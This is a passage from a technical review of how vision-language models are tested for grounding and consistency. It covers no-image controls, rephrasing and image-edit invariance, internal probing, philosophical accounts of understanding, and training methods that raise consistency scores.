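
Zhou and colleagues also looked for visual evidence inside the models. They used 197 pairs of normal and altered images from Vo and colleagues' set, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same number for the altered image. Rewording the question as an instruction to count produced almost the same results, so the model would probably pass a rephrasing test on many of the altered images with a wrong answer.

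The researchers trained small classifiers to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a classifier at at least one middle layer still gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. But in all three models, changes in this internal count were only weakly related to changes in the output until the later layers.

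To test cause and effect, they ran the 3B model on a normal image and, one layer at a time, replaced its internal state at the last token of the prompt with the state from the altered image. They then measured how far the output moved toward the altered count. The replacement had little effect until about layer 21 of 36. At layer 27, the average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223. Replacing the state after the final layer, which reproduces the full effect of the altered image, gave a shift of 0.301.

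Zhou and colleagues conclude that visual evidence is available in the middle layers but influences the answer only late. Their experiment supports the claim about late influence better than the claim about availability in the middle layers. After a replacement in a middle layer, the later layers can still read the normal image and may overwrite the replaced state. The jump at layer 27 came from the attention step, which can still draw on the image. The small effect in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to use evidence it already had there. The researchers ran this causal test on only one small model.

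### Three explanations and how to separate them

An answer can survive the loss of its evidence for at least three reasons. Coarse cues may be enough, as when a baseball field suggests a glove. The evidence may appear elsewhere in the image, for example as a second glove on a bench. Or the answer may come from a language prior and not depend on the image at all. Three controls help to separate these explanations:

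| Explanation | No image | Unrelated image | Object replaced, with no other trace of it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse cues | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer stays and is wrong |
| Evidence elsewhere | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Language prior | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays and is wrong |

These are tendencies, since a model can also arrive at the same answer by chance.

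Evidence elsewhere in the photograph probably doesn't explain most of the errors in Lan and colleagues' replacement test, because they kept only photographs with a single clear target and checked the edits by hand. It is harder to tell whether the errors come from coarse cues or a language prior, because their "no image" condition was actually a black image. Five of the seven models answered "no" to every POPE question about it, but "no" is the correct answer for a black image, so this doesn't show what the models would say from the question alone.

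A blank image, which PSF-Med also used, can have a very different effect from no image. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose driving actions from pictures of a road. SmolVLM kept its choice in 90% of cases when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, but in only 10% when there was no image. The same tests show why a noise floor matters. Kimi K3 repeated its earlier choice only 21% of the time when it received the identical picture again, and 23% of the time with a blank one, so the comparison can't show whether it used the picture.

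In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several replacements, including a real photograph that didn't match the question. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. The table gives the average of the model's accuracies for the two possible answers, so always choosing the same answer would score 50%.

| Relation | Original | Grey | Noise | Scrambled | Mismatched photograph |
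|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 47.4% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 66.5% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| In front or behind | 31.6% | 46.3% | 42.7% | 48.9% | 45.7% |

The left-right answers clearly depended on the image. The above-below answers were just as accurate with a grey image or the wrong photograph, which suggests a language prior. Liao and colleagues describe this prior as a default to "above". A fixed default would score only 50%, however, so the model probably also used the objects named in the question, as lamps are more often above tables than below them. For front and behind, the model did worse with the correct image than without it, so it was using the image but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

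Replacing the object can also show that a model does use it. When Meivar and colleagues replaced the object in their size questions with a different one, accuracy clearly fell for eight of the 12 models, by up to 20.3 percentage points, so those eight were not estimating sizes from the name in the question alone.

### How much models can answer without an image

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. In a separate test with 200 questions about missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues argue that a grounded model should refuse to answer and ask for the missing image.

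The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On one set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, so it kept only about half of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for questions meant to test the reading of medical images.

The result also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when told that the image was missing and instructed to guess. A no-image control with an instruction to guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

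To build a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Three models guessing independently would remove about 49% of five-option questions by chance. The remaining questions also tend to be those whose correct answer looks unlikely from the text. On one cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores on the cleaned benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of a model's visual ability.

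A language prior helps much less on other benchmarks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses questions designed to require the image. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged about 95% on ordinary questions when noise replaced the images, but did much worse on questions about counterintuitive scenes. A high score without images shows that a model can answer those questions from the text, but it doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them.

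### Hidden objects in MM-R3

An early benchmark combined tests of invariance with a test of inference about missing evidence. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, measured the consistency of nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on three tasks:

- Question rephrasing: the models answered three rewordings of the same question, written by GPT-3.5.
- Image restyling: the models described a place shown in four visual styles, such as greyscale and mosaic.
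- Context reasoning: the models saw a photograph with one object masked in three different ways, using lines, shapes or colours, and had to name the object.

Two answers counted as consistent if a program rated their meanings as similar enough. GPT-4o's answers were consistent 61% of the time on rephrasing, 80% on restyling and 49% on context reasoning.

The first two tasks are invariance tests if the rewording or new style preserves what the answer depends on. People judged 93% of a sample of rewordings and 86% of a sample of restyled images to be equivalent to the originals. The third task asks, "What kind of object is in the masked region?" The mask covers the object, so the model has to infer it from the surroundings. A model that relies on the scene to say "bench" does well here but makes errors when the bench has been replaced with something else. A model that says it can't tell gets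 no credit for accuracy.

| | Accuracy on masked objects | Consistency across three masks | Consistency when the same image is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 95% | not measured |
| Gemini | 55% | 45% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 49% | 60% |
| BLIP-2 | 28% | 82% | 100% |

People gave consistent answers but were wrong about a third of the time, so the surroundings often suggest an object but aren't enough to identify it. BLIP-2 was nearly as consistent and usually wrong. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers 40% of the time even when the image was the same, so changing the mask accounts for only a small part of its inconsistency. Some changed answers may be justified, because a few lines across an object can leave visible parts that a solid shape would hide.

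## What a changed answer shows about understanding

When a model gives different answers to two equivalent questions, it is tempting to conclude that it doesn't understand them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands two equivalent questions about the same image gives them the same answer.
2. The model gave different answers to two equivalent questions about the same image.
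3. Therefore, the model failed to understand at least one of the questions.

"Understand" here means only working out what is being asked. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who objects to it has to show that a premise is false.

### Should understanding produce stable answers?

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) supports the first premise. It treats paraphrase as a way to assess how well a language model represents meaning, because a model that can express the same meaning in many forms must represent more than particular words.

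Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement for belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists coherence as one of four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief. If a researcher reads a belief from the model's internal state, that belief shouldn't change when the sentence is rephrased. The model should also be as sure that "the cup is to the right of the dog" as that "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein add that coherence comes in degrees and that people aren't perfectly coherent either.

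In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel proposes a behavioural test for "belief*", meaning belief without any assumption of consciousness. A model has a belief* if it consistently gives the same answer in the same or similar words, rarely denies it, draws the obvious inferences from it, and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this test on the periodic table. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. Schwitzgebel thinks models do much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and warns against setting a standard that people couldn't meet.

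On both views, one changed answer is weak evidence about a model's understanding in general. Researchers need to measure how often its answers change, preferably for each topic. An early attempt, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), found that small text models gave the same output for 69.5% of paraphrase pairs on one dataset and 25.8% on another.

The first premise also has a counterexample. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, points out that "furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub, but a speaker may learn each word normally and still wonder whether they mean the same plant. That speaker could accept a sentence about furze but not the same sentence about gorse. One reply is that the speaker doesn't really understand one of the words. In teaching notes on a similar case, where a man doesn't realise that "Londres" and "London" are the same city, Holton (2005) observes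 that by such a strict standard, very many other speakers don't understand the name either.

Kripke's case matters for tests that swap technical terms, because a model may have learned "pleural effusion" and "pleural fluid" from different texts without connecting them. It doesn't apply to the two questions about monarch butterflies that Rosenfeld and colleagues asked, because both questions use the same nouns.

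### Did the model really give two answers to one question?

The second premise is false if the two questions aren't equivalent. Even a low rate of faulty rewrites matters when a tester writes many versions of each question. If 2% of rewrites changed the meaning at random, about 18% of questions with ten rewrites would have at least one faulty version. The best check is to have people answer both versions. In the rephrasing test in *CARETS*, people gave the same answer to both questions in 96.6% of pairs, so faulty pairs can't explain most of the models' changes.

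The changed answer may also be noise. A tester can check this by running each wording many times and comparing the most common answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this with two text models that chose the better of two responses. Each model judged ten questions 20 times with each of two prompts. GPT-4o-mini's most common choice differed between the prompts on two questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on three. Single-run noise is unlikely to explain these differences unless the 20 runs were almost evenly split. But the test was very small, and one prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts weren't fully equivalent.

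Finally, the tester may have misread the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity of text models to wording. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with this method, but half a point when another language model judged the written answers.

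Better scoring removes much of the apparent instability, but not all of it. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template.

### The Bar-Ilan study

In November 2025, Rosenfeld and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University tested small image edits and rewordings on the same questions. They mainly used NaturalBench, a benchmark of 7,600 image-question pairs. Each question comes with two images that have different correct answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right.

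They made 21 edited versions of each image without adding any text:

- Eight shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. Pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other.
- Eight added a border of 4 to 16 pixels or cropped the same amount from each side.
- Three shrank the image to 90% of its size, and two of these then padded it back to the original size.
- Two rotated it by 30 degrees, one in each direction.

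For each kind of edit, the table shows the share of images for which at least one edit changed the model's answer. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from only the first 560 images.

| Model | Released | Shift | Border or crop | Shrink | Shrink and pad | Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2025 | 24% | 21% | 9% | 12% | 30% |
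| InternVL3.5-8B | 2025 | 14% | 14% | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2024 | 14% | 13% | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2023 | 11% | 11% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 17% | 17% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 2024 | 19% | 18% | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because an answer has more chances to change across eight shifts than with one shrunken image. These models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

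Rosenfeld and colleagues made six more versions by writing text on the image, such as *Answer "No"*. These overlays changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers on 92% of images and are the main reason its overall figure reaches 93%. Because the overlays add an instruction, following one is a different problem from changing an answer when the image shifts by a few pixels.

Changed answers were concentrated on certain images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 27 edits changed the answer about 7% of the time, and 36% of images had at least one changed answer. If each edit had independently had a 7% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of images would have had at least one. The conclusion is the same without the overlays. The other 21 edits also changed about 7% of answers, which would have affected 78% of images if the changes were independent, but the true figure can't be higher than the 36% for all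 27 edits.

Some of the edits could change the correct answer. Rotating an image could change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", so the researchers used a language model to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't. Rotation changed more answers in the first group, but it also changed many in the second. On another benchmark, SeedBench, shifts affected 31% of counting questions and 14% of questions about the whole scene. A shift can split an object at the edge of the image and move part of it to the opposite side, so a few of the changed counts may have been reasonable.

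For the rewording test, a language model wrote ten new versions of each question. For 67% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version. Its answers were somewhat less stable when the researchers translated the questions into 11 languages and asked for answers in English.

### Was the model unsure?

Someone looking at an unclear photograph might understand both questions and still guess differently each time. The first premise therefore applies only when the person or model knows the answer.

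Uncertainty explains much of the instability in the Bar-Ilan study. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NaturalBench items where its answer never changed.

| Answer stayed the same under | Share of items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (all items) | 100% | 78.7% |
| Rewording | 67% | 85% |
| Image edits | 71% | 88% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% |
| Rewording and image edits | 55% | 89% |
| All three | 43% | 91% |

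The 71% for image edits is higher than the 64% implied by the earlier figure of 36%, so the two analyses may have used different sets of edits. The figures also imply an accuracy of about 69% on the items whose answers changed at least once, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the model had some useful information about many of those items.

The model's confidence correlated at 0.76 with its stability under image edits, but only at 0.28 with its stability under rewording. Uncertainty therefore seems to explain the effects of image edits better than those of rewording. Faulty rewrites could have weakened the second correlation, though, because they can change the correct answer regardless of the model's confidence.

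Items that were stable under image edits also tended to be stable under rewording. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether confidence explained this link by calculating mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Confidence accounted for most of the link, but 27.6% of the mutual information remained after they controlled for it. They sorted each quantity into ten bins, and having few items in each combination of bins can inflate the remainder, but they report that the number of bins made little difference.

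Some of the instability may come from the questions themselves, since some are probably difficult or ambiguous for many models. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right, using only the stability of smaller open models on the same questions. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while using Gemini's own confidence identified 21%. But the models' stability was only weakly correlated (0.11 to 0.35), so much of the instability was specific to each model.

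Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with similar edits in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Shifting the image made 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers wrong and 618 of its wrong answers right. One would expect counts this close if many of the changes came from questions where the model had only a weak preference.

Uncertainty doesn't explain every changed answer. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted the butterfly image by a few pixels, the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to "yes" changed by a large amount, not just from slightly above 50% to slightly below it. A model can therefore switch from one confident answer to the opposite one after an irrelevant change. When a model is uncertain, the cause may be the wording rather than the image. Replacing the image with a clear written description would help to separate these possibilities.

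### Competence and performance

A model may also have the ability to answer a question but fail to use it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with an English speaker who knows the correct form but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

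We can tell these cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers taught one sign language, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

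Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and describe three things that can hide it:

- The task may demand an unrelated skill. A model may give the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability but fail when asked which version is better English.
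- The model may not have enough computation. It may get a problem wrong when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can write out the steps.
- Another process may interfere. A network that has learned a general method for addition may still produce wrong answers because of examples it memorised earlier.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) likewise suggests looking for competence in a model's probabilities and performance in its prompted answers. In VQA, a tester could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "There are two butterflies" and "There are not two butterflies" given the image, without asking a question.

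Interference seems to be common in vision-language models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten models on 493 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", simple classifiers could still read the colour in the image from its early layers almost as well as when it answered correctly. The difference appeared in the final layer, where the usual colour had become stronger than the one in the image. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) translated models' internal representations of images into words, and also found that models failed more often to use visual information than to represent it. Qin and colleagues similarly distinguished between having knowledge of categories and using it.

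These results don't prove that the models could have answered correctly, because a classifier can extract information that the model cannot use. *Arbitration Failure* replaced the models' internal states for the blue banana with those for a yellow one, which switched 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour. This shows that the answers depend on those states, but not that the models could have used them when they failed. Attempts to strengthen the visual signal increased correct answers by at most 3.8%.

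The distinction is also harder to apply to rewording. If a model counts the butterflies correctly under one wording, it can evidently see them. But a rephrasing test measures whether the model can work out what differently worded questions mean. If it fails on one of them, saying that it would have understood another wording only restates the failure. To call this a performance failure, a tester has to identify some other obstacle, such as a wording that prompts a different kind of reply.

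*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced whether a model's answers depended more on its internal states at the words or at the image. For questions about where one object was relative to another, the states at the words determined 87% to 98% of the answers under each of three published wordings. But on recognition tasks, switching from multiple choice to an open question changed which states mattered more. Changing the answer format may therefore interfere with an ability more than lightly rewording the question does.

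The claim that a model has an ability it failed to show could excuse any failure unless it names a specific obstacle that can be tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mistake of seeing human-like abilities in a model too readily, and the opposite mistake of denying an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way. If the two questions in a pair should have the same answer and the model confidently gives opposite answers in repeated runs, it has failed to apply an understanding of at least one of them. A further test is needed to show whether it lacks that understanding altogether.

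### Does the same answer show understanding?

Giving the same answer to two equivalent questions is much weaker evidence that a model understood them than a changed answer is that it didn't, because a model can be consistent in many other ways. A model that always says "yes" is perfectly stable, as Sadanandan and Behzadan found when they trained one only for consistency.

A model can also be stable because it relies on the question and ignores the image. SlideChat was the most stable of the four systems that Zhang and colleagues tested on tissue slides, but its accuracy didn't measurably fall when they removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one, so its stability isn't evidence that it understood the slides. Many of the answers in Zhou and colleagues' study also stayed the same when the whole image was blurred. Invariance tests need blank-image checks, like those in PSF-Med, to detect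 when a model is ignoring the image.

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was the least accurate of the eight models Wani and colleagues tested, and also the most stable. It was right 33.0% of the time on SeedBench, where guessing would score about 25%, and at least one edit changed its answer on 19.9% of images. Gemma-3-12B was right 53.0% of the time, but at least one edit changed its answer on 67.1% of images. The edits counted here include text overlays, so part of the difference may come from how readily each model follows instructions written on an image.

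Wani and colleagues also argue that an unchanged answer can hide a large change inside the model. They measured how far each edit moved the internal representation of Qwen3-VL-2B's answer, as a share of the typical distance between unrelated images. Shifts, crops and changes of scale moved it by 4% to 6%, rotation by 9%, and overlays with instructions by 78%. Only the overlays are therefore evidence of a large hidden change, and the representation should change when text is added to the image. On Schwitzgebel's view, a changed internal state wouldn't count against belief* as long as the model's behaviour remained stable in a wide range of situations.

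A stable answer is more informative when a model cannot do well on the test by always giving the same answer. NaturalBench ensures this by asking the same question about images for which the correct answers are opposite. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was still wrong on 9% of the NaturalBench items it answered consistently under every kind of change. These mistakes make up a little under a fifth of all its errors, and rewording the questions would not have revealed them.

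### What to test next

A pattern of answers often has several possible explanations. For each pattern, the table lists a further test that would help distinguish between those explanations.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings get different answers in single runs | Noise, or sensitivity to wording | Run each wording many times and compare the most common answers |
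| The scored answers differ, but the written replies seem to agree | A scoring error, or a real change | Have people compare the full replies |
| The answer changes only with certain rewrites | A faulty pair, two terms the model hasn't connected, or trouble with a grammatical form | Have people answer both versions, then use the same term or form in other questions |
| The same items change under both rewording and image edits | Uncertainty about the image, or an ambiguous question | Enlarge the relevant object, and check whether people agree on the answer |
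| The answer changes with the image but not with a written description of it | Poor vision, or a failure to use visual information | Read the information from the model's internal states, then strengthen it and see whether the answer improves |
| The answer also changes with a written description | Trouble with the wording, or a missing concept | Ask about the concept directly, and try the same wording with familiar concepts |
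| The answer never changes under rewording | Understanding, a constant answer, or inattention to part of the question | Add negations and antonyms that reverse the correct answer |
| The answer stays the same without the image | A language prior, or a default answer | Use an image in which the expected answer is wrong |

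## What it means to train a model to pass

Training can remove many of the failures these tests reveal. That makes it harder to tell whether the original failures showed a lack of understanding, and whether the model understands once it passes.

The last experiment in *CARETS* shows how large the effect can be. Jimenez and colleagues added 95,000 questions to LXMERT's training data, equal to 9.9% of the training set. The questions followed the test's templates and had a similar mix of types, but their photographs came from GQA's training split, so the model could not have memorised the answers to the test questions.

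| Test | Comprehensive accuracy, original | After added questions | People | Self-consistency after added questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 61.9% | 81.5% | 85.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Argument order | 51.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| Hypernym | 77.4% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Negation | 17.0% | 83.6% | 74.5% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Antonym | 65.0% | 76.7% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% |

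The gains were 19.6 percentage points on rephrasing, 27.8 on order and 66.6 on negation. Accuracy on ordinary GQA questions stayed at about 70.6%. The paper gives no results for visual obfuscation.

The paper lists the new accuracy on the antonym test as 65.0%, which must be a mistake, because accuracy can't be lower than comprehensive accuracy. The correct figure is probably 85.0%, since the paper reports a gain of 5.5 points over the original 79.5%, and the formula for yes/no tests also gives 85.0%.

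### Scoring higher than people

After the extra training, LXMERT scored higher than people on all three measures for negation. On the order test, it was more accurate than people (82.1% against 79.1%) but less consistent.

These results are more informative about the human baseline than about LXMERT. On the order test, people gave the same response to both questions in 98.8% of pairs, but were right both times in only 78.8%. So in about a fifth of the pairs, their responses were consistent but scored as wrong. Some of these responses were "ambiguous", and others may reflect a disagreement with the annotators about, say, whether a van is white or grey. LXMERT could learn the annotators' habits from the added questions, but the people in the comparison had no chance to learn them.

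On the negation test, the added questions also taught LXMERT how to answer "Are there no apples?", which people can reasonably answer in two ways. The human figures are rough as well. They come from samples of 100 pairs per question type, and comprehensive accuracy for negation (74.5%) is higher than accuracy on the negated questions alone (74.0%), which is impossible.

### Was it a failure of understanding?

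The amount of training a model needs to pass a test is a clue to what it was missing when it failed. A student who fails a French test but passes after five minutes with the instructions probably already understood French, whereas one who needs a year of lessons did not.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained a model a little further on examples from a test it had failed, then measured its performance on both that test and the original one. If the model does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the original score falls, the habits that help on one dataset may not help on the other.

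One test for text models that judge whether one sentence follows from another added "and false is not true" to the second sentence. The addition misled models that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. Training one model on a hundred of these altered examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the original and altered tests. The model could have learned to ignore the added phrase, so the improvement doesn't show that it understood negation.

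A test of numerical reasoning was even easier to learn without reasoning about numbers. The same model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its performance on the original data fell. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of the test correctly. For example, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the correct label was nearly always "neutral".

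LXMERT's GQA accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that its original training data lacked variety. But 95,000 questions are enough to teach a model something new, so the experiment can't show whether LXMERT already had the abilities it needed. Training separate copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions would have been more informative. The experiment does show that a system of this design can learn to answer the test questions, which is roughly what Jimenez and colleagues conclude.

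### Cycle-consistency training

*Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* introduced an early method for making answers less sensitive to wording, without a supply of ready-made paraphrases. It pairs a VQA system with a second network that writes questions. Each training example has an image, a question and a correct answer, and goes through three steps:

1. The VQA system answers the question.
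2. The second network receives that answer and the image features the system attended to, and writes a question of its own. It learns to reproduce the original question, but added random noise varies the result.
3. The VQA system answers the new question. Training pushes this answer towards the correct answer to the original question.

The second network often writes bad questions, since an answer such as "yes" fits a huge number of questions. A filter therefore keeps a new question only if the VQA system answers it correctly or its encoding is very similar to that of the original. Accuracy on a standard VQA test fell by 3 to 5 points without the filter and rose slightly above the starting level with it. The third step begins only after 5,500 rounds of training, because two untrained networks could produce questions and answers that are consistent with each other but useless.

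Shah and colleagues tested the method on VQA-Rephrasings, which they never used for training. BUTD, which won the 2017 VQA competition, originally got all four versions of a question right in 34.5% of groups. Cycle-consistency training raised this to 42.6%, while accuracy on individual questions rose only from 60.6% to 61.7%. Most of the gain in fully correct groups therefore came from correct answers falling in the same groups more often.

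BAN improved by a similar amount, from 39.9% to 48.2%, though the scores printed for the original BAN are slightly inconsistent. By definition, the drop from CS(2) to CS(3) must be at least as large as the drop from CS(3) to CS(4), but here it is smaller.

These gains are much smaller than LXMERT's, but they are better evidence of a general ability because people wrote the test questions independently of the training method.

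### Making answers agree at test time

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjust a model while it is being tested. Their method takes several variants of one test item, such as three wordings of a question, and doesn't use the correct answer:

1. The model answers every variant.
2. The program groups similar replies and takes the most common reply from the largest group as a provisional answer.
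3. It updates the model's weights so that every variant becomes more likely to produce that answer. A second training objective brings the word probabilities for the different variants closer together.
4. After up to four updates, it keeps the version of the model whose replies agree most.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-7B on the three tasks of MM-R3.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
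|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 66.7% | 72.1% | 65.8% | 93.6% |
| Restyled images | 21.1% | 22.6% | 61.7% | 99.1% |
| Masked objects | 29.1% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 99.5% |

On the last two tasks, the model's answers became almost perfectly consistent but remained mostly wrong. Accuracy was measured by close text matches, which may be too strict for descriptions of restyled images, but a measure based on meaning also rose far less than consistency did.

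The consistency scores are no longer very informative about the model, because the method trains it to agree on the same variants that the test scores. A program that collected the replies and returned the most common one for every variant would score 100% without changing the model. If two of three replies contain the same mistake, the method trains the model to repeat it in the third.

A separate check avoids this problem. The researchers adapted each model to three rewordings of a question and then tested it on the original wording, which they had left out. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 54.7% to 56.1% for LLaVA-NeXT, but fell from 55.1% to 54.0% for LLaVA-1.5. For two of the three models, then, some of the benefit carried over to the wording left out of the adaptation.

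Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the masked objects from 16.1% to 63.9%, while test-time adaptation raised it to only 31.0%. Consistency was similar, at 75.0% with fine-tuning and 72.1% with test-time adaptation.

*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also adapts models without using correct answers, but to reduce the effect of putting the question before the image. The models it tested were more accurate when the image came first.

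### Removing order from the model's input

In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) change how the model processes items whose order shouldn't matter. By contrast, prompting a model to put evidence in a standard order, as in FACET-PROBE, leaves the model's design unchanged.

Order normally affects a model in two ways. Each token has a position number that influences how much attention it receives, and each token's representation can depend only on earlier tokens. The representation of the second answer option can therefore depend on the first, but not the other way round.

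The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on 75 four-option questions, with the options in all 24 orders. It gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. This fell to 20% when they tied only the position numbers to the content of the options, and to 27% when they tied only the visibility of other tokens to it. When they did both, it rose to 96%.

One practical method gives all the options the same starting position and stops them from attending to one another, while the rest of the prompt can still attend to all of them. In exact arithmetic, the order of the options then can't affect the answer. LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer in every order for 93% of the questions with 16-bit numbers and 100% with 32-bit numbers, so rounding caused the remaining changes.

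These changes can lower accuracy, because the model was trained with ordinary positions. Cheng and colleagues correct for this with distillation, training the modified model to match the probabilities that the unmodified model gives the options when it answers about 1,600 questions in their original order. This training changes only a small set of weights added to the attention layers.

The table averages results for three small models over eight settings, which reorder answer options, images, worked examples, or the image and the question.

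| | Original model | Shared positions | Shared positions and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every order | 73.2% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Average accuracy over all orders | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Right in every order | 53.3% | 62.5% | 65.6% |

The average accuracy in the second column is unchanged, but shared positions lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 3.6 points and raised Qwen's by 3.1. When the researchers swapped the image and the question, they had to let each use information from the other, because separating them had lowered accuracy by about 16 points.

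This is a useful way to make a model more reliable. For two of the three models, it also produced more correct answers than a vote over every possible order, which needs up to 24 runs per question. But almost all the consistency comes from the design, not from anything the model learned. Someone has to mark which parts of the input are interchangeable before the model runs, so the model never has to work out where order matters.

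### Did the model learn the concept or the templates?

LXMERT may have learned what "no" means, or it may have learned which sentence patterns call for the opposite answer. Learning from examples doesn't rule out understanding, since people learn words from examples too. But a test contains only a small sample of the questions it is meant to represent, and a model trained on the test's templates may do well on that sample without doing well on the rest.

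Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) measured this gap for text models in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. They trained BERT, an older language model, on a mixture of ordinary data and CheckList tests, leaving some tests out. The scores below combine the share of tests passed with accuracy on ordinary data.

| Task | No training on tests | Kinds of test included in training | Kind of test left out | Whole capability left out |
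|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Recognising equivalent questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

Most of the improvement in sentiment analysis carried over to new kinds of test, but none of the improvement in reading comprehension did. Accuracy on ordinary data changed by less than a point in all three tasks, so we can't tell from LXMERT's steady GQA accuracy which kind of learning took place.

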